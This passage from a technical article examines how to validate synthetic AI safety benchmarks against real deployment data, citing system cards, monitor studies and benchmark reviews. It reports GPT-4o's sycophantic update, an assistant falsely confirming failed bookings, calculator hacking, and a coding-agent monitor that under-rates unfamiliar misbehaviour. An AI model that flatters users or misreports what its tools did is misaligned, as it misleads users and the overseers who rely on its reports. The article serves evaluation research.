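OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but it has not yet completed a second check like the one for GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated rates for GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4's traffic and warned that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that the simulation had changed too much to compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates.

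The GPT-5.6 card reports a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content, but this is an environment error. It comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it excludes any change in what users ask and any difference between the old model and the new one. A median forecast error would probably be higher.

Production data could also help resolve a difference between the card's simulation and its Challenging Prompts results. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, about 40% more often than GPT-5.5's 0.05%. On Challenging Prompts, Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content but clearly worse on gore, with 29% of replies unsafe compared with 20%. The simulation found no significant change in gore. Both gore results may be correct if Sol handles the hardest requests worse but users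 seldom make them. The predicted increase in sexual content may also be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories.

### Finding failures that nobody listed

A forecast needs a list of behaviours to count, so it matters whether step 3 can find new ones. Williams and colleagues report that calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in these ChatGPT deployments, and their later audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1 found it. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. They conclude that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is weak because it consists of one success with a fairly common behaviour.

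OpenAI tested how well its monitor of internal coding agents, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, handles unknown failures. To imitate one, the researchers removed the description of one category from the monitor's instructions and ran it on real transcripts from that held-out category. Of the cases it had previously rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mostly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could easily miss a serious new failure that the monitor had rated 2.

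The same monitor had recall of 100% and 99.1% on two benchmarks. On real transcripts, its recall was 97.6% for the 21 that people labelled severity 3, but only 69% for 63 borderline ones. The benchmark scores were therefore close to real recall on clear cases but much too high for ambiguous ones. The figures from real transcripts may also be too high, because they can't include failures that nobody found.

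### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

The tests on fixed datasets generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and went ahead with the release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured it.

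The pre-release tests were not designed to measure sycophancy, so this case shows a gap in their coverage, not that synthetic benchmarks fail to predict behaviour in deployment. The A/B test also missed the problem, even though it used real conversations, because it relied mainly on user preferences and people often like flattery. A simulation with the same measures might have missed it too. An audit for unlisted behaviour could have caught the problem, and so could a simple synthetic test of sycophancy, if OpenAI had required one before release. The company said afterwards that it would add such a test.

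### What synthetic tests are still needed for

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Some of the most serious failures may be far rarer. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. If that simulation found no such failures, it would rule out only rates above roughly three in a million.

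A synthetic test can put the model in the dangerous situation every time. Suppose a situation arises in one of every five million conversations, and the model does something disastrous in 20% of those cases. The overall failure rate is one in 25 million conversations, which no realistic simulation would detect, but 1,000 generated versions of the situation should produce about 200 failures. The developer would then know that the model is dangerous in that situation, provided the model treats the generated versions like real ones. The overall failure rate would still depend on how often the situation arises.

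Past conversations also can't show how a model will use abilities that older models lacked. If the customer service company gives its assistant a tool for issuing refunds, no old conversation will contain a refund call or an error from the refund system. Users may also make new requests once they learn that refunds are possible. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Generated conversations can cover the new tool before anyone has used it.

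These limits suggest a division of labour:

| Question before release | Better source of test cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often will a common, known failure occur? | Recorded conversations | They contain cases in nearly the right proportions |
| Has an ordinary failure appeared that nobody expected? | Recorded conversations | Nobody has to imagine the situation first |
| What will the model do in a rare and dangerous situation? | Generated or adversarial cases | A sample of traffic may contain no example |
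| How will the model use a new tool? | Generated cases | Older conversations don't include the tool |
| Does one particular feature cause the failure? | Generated cases | The developer can vary that feature and hold the others constant |

A developer can also combine the approaches by sampling recorded conversations unevenly, which Williams and colleagues propose for future work on rare risks. If 2% of the customer service company's old conversations include a failed tool call, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 200. The company could instead replay 5,000 conversations with failures and 5,000 without, then use importance weighting to restore the original proportions. Unlike generated conversations, these would contain real tool failures.

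## How to validate a synthetic benchmark

Validating a benchmark means checking whether its scores support the claims people base on them. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, a test of whether an assistant is honest about failed bookings lacks construct validity if it actually measures how well the assistant reads error messages. A test with construct validity may still lack predictive validity, which means that its scores don't predict behaviour in deployment. This can happen if it tests honesty only in situations that customers never encounter.

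### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords, a language model and finally 29 expert reviewers to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. The reviewers answered the same questions about each paper. They agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, so the review's percentages are approximate.

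Of these papers, 78.2% defined the property they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Every task was artificial in 28.5% of the benchmarks, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, though this could be as little as an argument that the design reflected what users want. Just 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

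Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for already known risks, 79% relied on pass or fail rates, and 68% used single-turn conversations. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They report that 34 used sandboxes and that nobody had validated the results against data on real incidents.

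Li, Fung and colleagues also compared how 11 models ranked on four of these benchmarks. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when rankings are identical, was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 for four random rankings. This suggests that a good score for one risk is poor evidence about another. It doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is invalid, because 10 of the 11 models scored zero on one benchmark and the other three covered different risks.

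The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, fine-tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The second study, like the GPT-4o update, shows a gap in coverage.

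### State the claim and the traffic

Suppose the customer service company's benchmark shows false confirmations after 15% of failed bookings. Before collecting any real data, the company should write down whether it will use the benchmark to rank models, predict the direction of a change or estimate a rate. It should also decide what result would count against the claim. For a claim about the rate, it might require the benchmark's rate to be within a factor of two of the real one.

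The company then has to specify the deployment distribution, for example all chats in English from July to September. It also has to use the same denominator as the benchmark. Suppose 2% of conversations include a failed booking, and the assistant gives a false confirmation after 5% of those. The rate is then 5% of failed bookings but only 0.1% of conversations. Because the benchmark contains only failed bookings, the company should compare the benchmark's 15% with the 5%. If it used the 0.1%, the benchmark would seem 150 times too high instead of three times too high.

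### Check what the benchmark measures

The company wants its split to change only whether the booking succeeds. It can take a conversation with a successful call and replace the tool's output with an error, leaving everything before that point the same. Error messages may still be longer than confirmations. To test whether length matters, the company can add harmless detail to the successful outputs and see whether the assistant starts making mistakes about them too.

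The outputs of failed tool calls may also be harder to understand. Suppose the assistant gives 30 false confirmations in 200 test conversations. The company can show the assistant those 30 outputs again and ask only whether each booking went through. If it gets 25 right, it probably understood most of the failures and misreported them, but if it gets 25 wrong, the benchmark mainly tests whether it can read tool outputs. Bean and colleagues recommend testing secondary skills like this separately.

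Comparisons with other benchmarks can expose the same problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. In one BBQ question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text, but a model could get this wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks.

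Desai and colleagues also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format and scoring method predicted agreement between rankings better than a shared subject did. If the company compares its benchmark with another test of honesty, it should choose one that is scored differently. Otherwise, the rankings may agree only because the scoring is similar. Weak agreement is harder to interpret, because a property such as honesty may have several parts that don't correlate.

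The company also needs to know whether the assistant has trained on the test scenarios. Besides searching for copies and paraphrases, it can write 200 new scenarios to the same specification and compare the failure rates. If the assistant does much better on the old scenarios, it has probably trained on them or something very similar. Bean and colleagues report that models' scores dropped significantly when researchers replaced the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with new ones of the same kind.

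### Correct for the grader's mistakes

To find the real failure rate, the company needs to know which replies in deployment were false. It will probably have a language model grade them, and the grader will make mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain a false confirmation. The grader flags 90% of these, which is its sensitivity, and also flags 0.5% of the other conversations by mistake. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 with false confirmations and about 500 of the rest. The measured rate is therefore 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate.

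If *r* is the reported rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the true rate *p* satisfies *r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes for failure rates as

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here the formula gives (0.5895% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this grader, the switch happens at about 4.8%, so the benchmark's true rate of 15% would be measured as 13.9%.

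When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate *f* can cause a large error in the corrected rate. If the company believed that *f* was 0.4% instead of 0.5%, it would get a corrected rate of 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it believed *f* was 0.6%, it would get a negative rate. To measure *f* with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 124,000 honest replies.

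It is much easier to grade only the conversations with failed bookings, which the company can find in its logs. The example has 2,000 of these, 100 with false confirmations. The grader correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about ten, so the measured rate is 4.98% when the true rate is 5%. This assumes the grader's error rates are the same on these conversations as on others. People should check that, because replies after a failure may be harder to grade. They also need to read some replies that the grader didn't flag, to find false confirmations it missed.

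Checking a grader on a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about its accuracy. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Given those three false positives, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The paper includes this uncertainty in its final intervals. That works for a common outcome, but such a rough estimate would be useless for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%. In the illustrative benchmark by Yu and colleagues, the grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 replies, which is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

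The company must also recheck the grader for each assistant it compares. Suppose a new assistant is just as honest as the old one, but its style raises the grader's false positive rate on failed bookings from 0.5% to 3%. Using the old correction, the company would estimate false confirmations at 7.7% instead of 5% and wrongly conclude the new assistant was worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar error in real data. Using one correction for both models in a comparison on a set of examination questions made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

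### Compare the benchmark with real use

To test a claim about ranking, the company needs benchmark scores and real failure rates for several models. Suppose it has six models and the correlation is 0.8. The usual way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation,

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is now the correlation. For *n* models, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval for *z* is −0.03 to 2.23. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is −0.03 to 0.98. Six models can't distinguish a nearly perfect benchmark from a useless one.

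With the same correlation, 20 models would give an interval of 0.55 to 0.92, and 50 would give 0.67 to 0.88. The company would need about 16 models for a lower limit of 0.5. These figures also assume that the models are independent, but several versions from one developer often share data and training methods. Twenty models from four families may therefore provide little more evidence than four unrelated models. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals.

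Few companies have used 16 models with real customers, so it is often easier to test whether the benchmark predicts the direction of a change. Each time a company updates its assistant, it can record whether the benchmark predicts more or fewer false confirmations, then check what happens. Five correct predictions in a row would occur by luck about 3% of the time. The company should decide beforehand how large a predicted change has to be to count, so that it can't later leave out the wrong predictions.

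One assistant is enough to test a claim about the rate, but a correct prediction for that assistant doesn't show that the benchmark would be right about another.

### Correct a large benchmark with a small real sample

If the company finds that its benchmark overstates how often the assistant gives false confirmations in real use, it may still be able to use the scores by reweighting them. Suppose half of the benchmark's failed bookings return an explicit error, after which the assistant gives a false confirmation 2% of the time. The other half return something unclear, such as "pending", and the rate is 28%. The average is 15%. In 10,000 recent failed bookings from real use, 95% returned an explicit error and 5% returned something unclear. Reweighting the benchmark to match gives 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 28% = 3.3%.

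Yu and colleagues propose a similar adjustment, which multiplies the share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of prompts about hate, about twice as many. Prompts about hate are also more common, so the estimated exposure is about six times as high for hate, at 69 cases per million queries compared with about 11 for self-harm. The estimate treats every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful.

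Both adjustments assume that a model fails equally often on benchmark cases and real cases of the same kind. The company can test this by having people read the replies to 500 real failed bookings chosen at random. Suppose they find false confirmations in 14 of the 470 replies to explicit errors (3%) and 12 of the 30 replies to unclear results (40%). The assistant did worse on both kinds of case than the benchmark predicted, so the estimate of 3.3% is too low.

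Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources without assuming that the benchmark is right. One version, which Fiedler describes, can be written as

estimate = *ȳ* + *λ*(*m*<sub>all</sub> − *m*<sub>sample</sub>).

Here *ȳ* is the failure rate people found in the sample, *m*<sub>all</sub> is the average prediction for all real cases, and *m*<sub>sample</sub> is the average prediction for the cases people read. The weight *λ* controls how much the predictions count, and analysts choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. In this example, the predictions are the benchmark's rates for the two kinds of failure. People found a failure rate of 5.2%. The predictions average 3.3% for all cases and 3.56% for the sample, which happened to contain slightly too many unclear results. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 5.2% + 3.3% − 3.56% = 4.9%, with a 95% interval of about 3.2% to 6.7%.

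Bad predictions make this estimate less precise but don't bias it, because any constant error in them cancels. However, the cases that people read must be a random sample of the traffic. If they read only complaints, the estimate will be wrong however good the benchmark is. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled cases come from a different distribution. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the grader's error rates are the same in both distributions. The company has to decide which assumption it can defend. It can usually arrange a random sample of its own traffic, but it can't control how its grader responds to new cases.

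The benchmark adds little precision here. If the company read the 500 replies and ignored the benchmark, its interval would be less than a tenth wider, because knowing the kind of failure doesn't tell the company much about whether a particular reply is false. The benchmark would help more if it predicted individual failures well.

### How long a validation lasts

A company can only validate a benchmark on models that people have already used. When it applies the benchmark to an unreleased assistant, it has to assume that the relationship between test scores and real behaviour will stay the same. That assumption is reasonable after a small update but much less reasonable if the model, system prompt or tools have changed. The earlier validation also no longer applies if the assistant was trained on near-copies of the benchmark.

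A validation can also go out of date when traffic changes. If unclear results rose from 5% to 20% of failed bookings, false confirmations would rise from about 5% to about 10%, based on the rates in the real sample, but the benchmark score would stay at 15%. The company could detect this shift without grading replies by tracking how often each kind of failure occurs.

The team should also keep reading a small random sample of failed bookings. If reviewers read 200 a month and the assistant falsely confirms 5% of them, they would expect to find about ten false confirmations. They would usually notice if the rate doubled, but not if it rose to 6%. It makes more sense to repeat the full comparison after any major change to the assistant, the grader or the traffic than to set a fixed expiry date, because no single date suits every benchmark.

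Relationships between benchmarks may last longer than a single generation of models. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on models released before and after October 2024 and got similar results. But they compared benchmarks with one another, so the study doesn't show how long a benchmark's relationship with behavior in deployment will last.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

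Only 34% of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed state explicitly which risks they cover. Li, Fung and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reports on agent benchmarks, including how realistic the environment is, how the authors checked the grader, and how often the agent refuses harmless tasks. For the customer service company, a useful report might include the following:

| Item | Example |
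|---|---|
| Claim | The benchmark estimates false confirmations per failed booking to within a factor of two |
| Deployment distribution | Chats in English from July to September |
| Test cases | 1,200 conversations based on 30 separate scenarios, with the generator's name and instructions |
| Versions | Exact versions of the assistant, system prompt, tools and grader, with dates |
| Grader | Sensitivity and false positive rate, with the number of labelled replies behind each |
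| Comparison | Benchmark 15%, real use 4.9% (95% interval 3.2% to 6.7%), so the claim failed |
| Cost of caution | How often the assistant reports a failure when the booking succeeded |
| Not covered | Refunds, phone calls and chats in other languages |

Publishing every test case would let other researchers look for mistakes, but the cases could then leak into training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some cases private. The company could publish its specification and a few complete scenarios, then let an outside reviewer inspect the rest.
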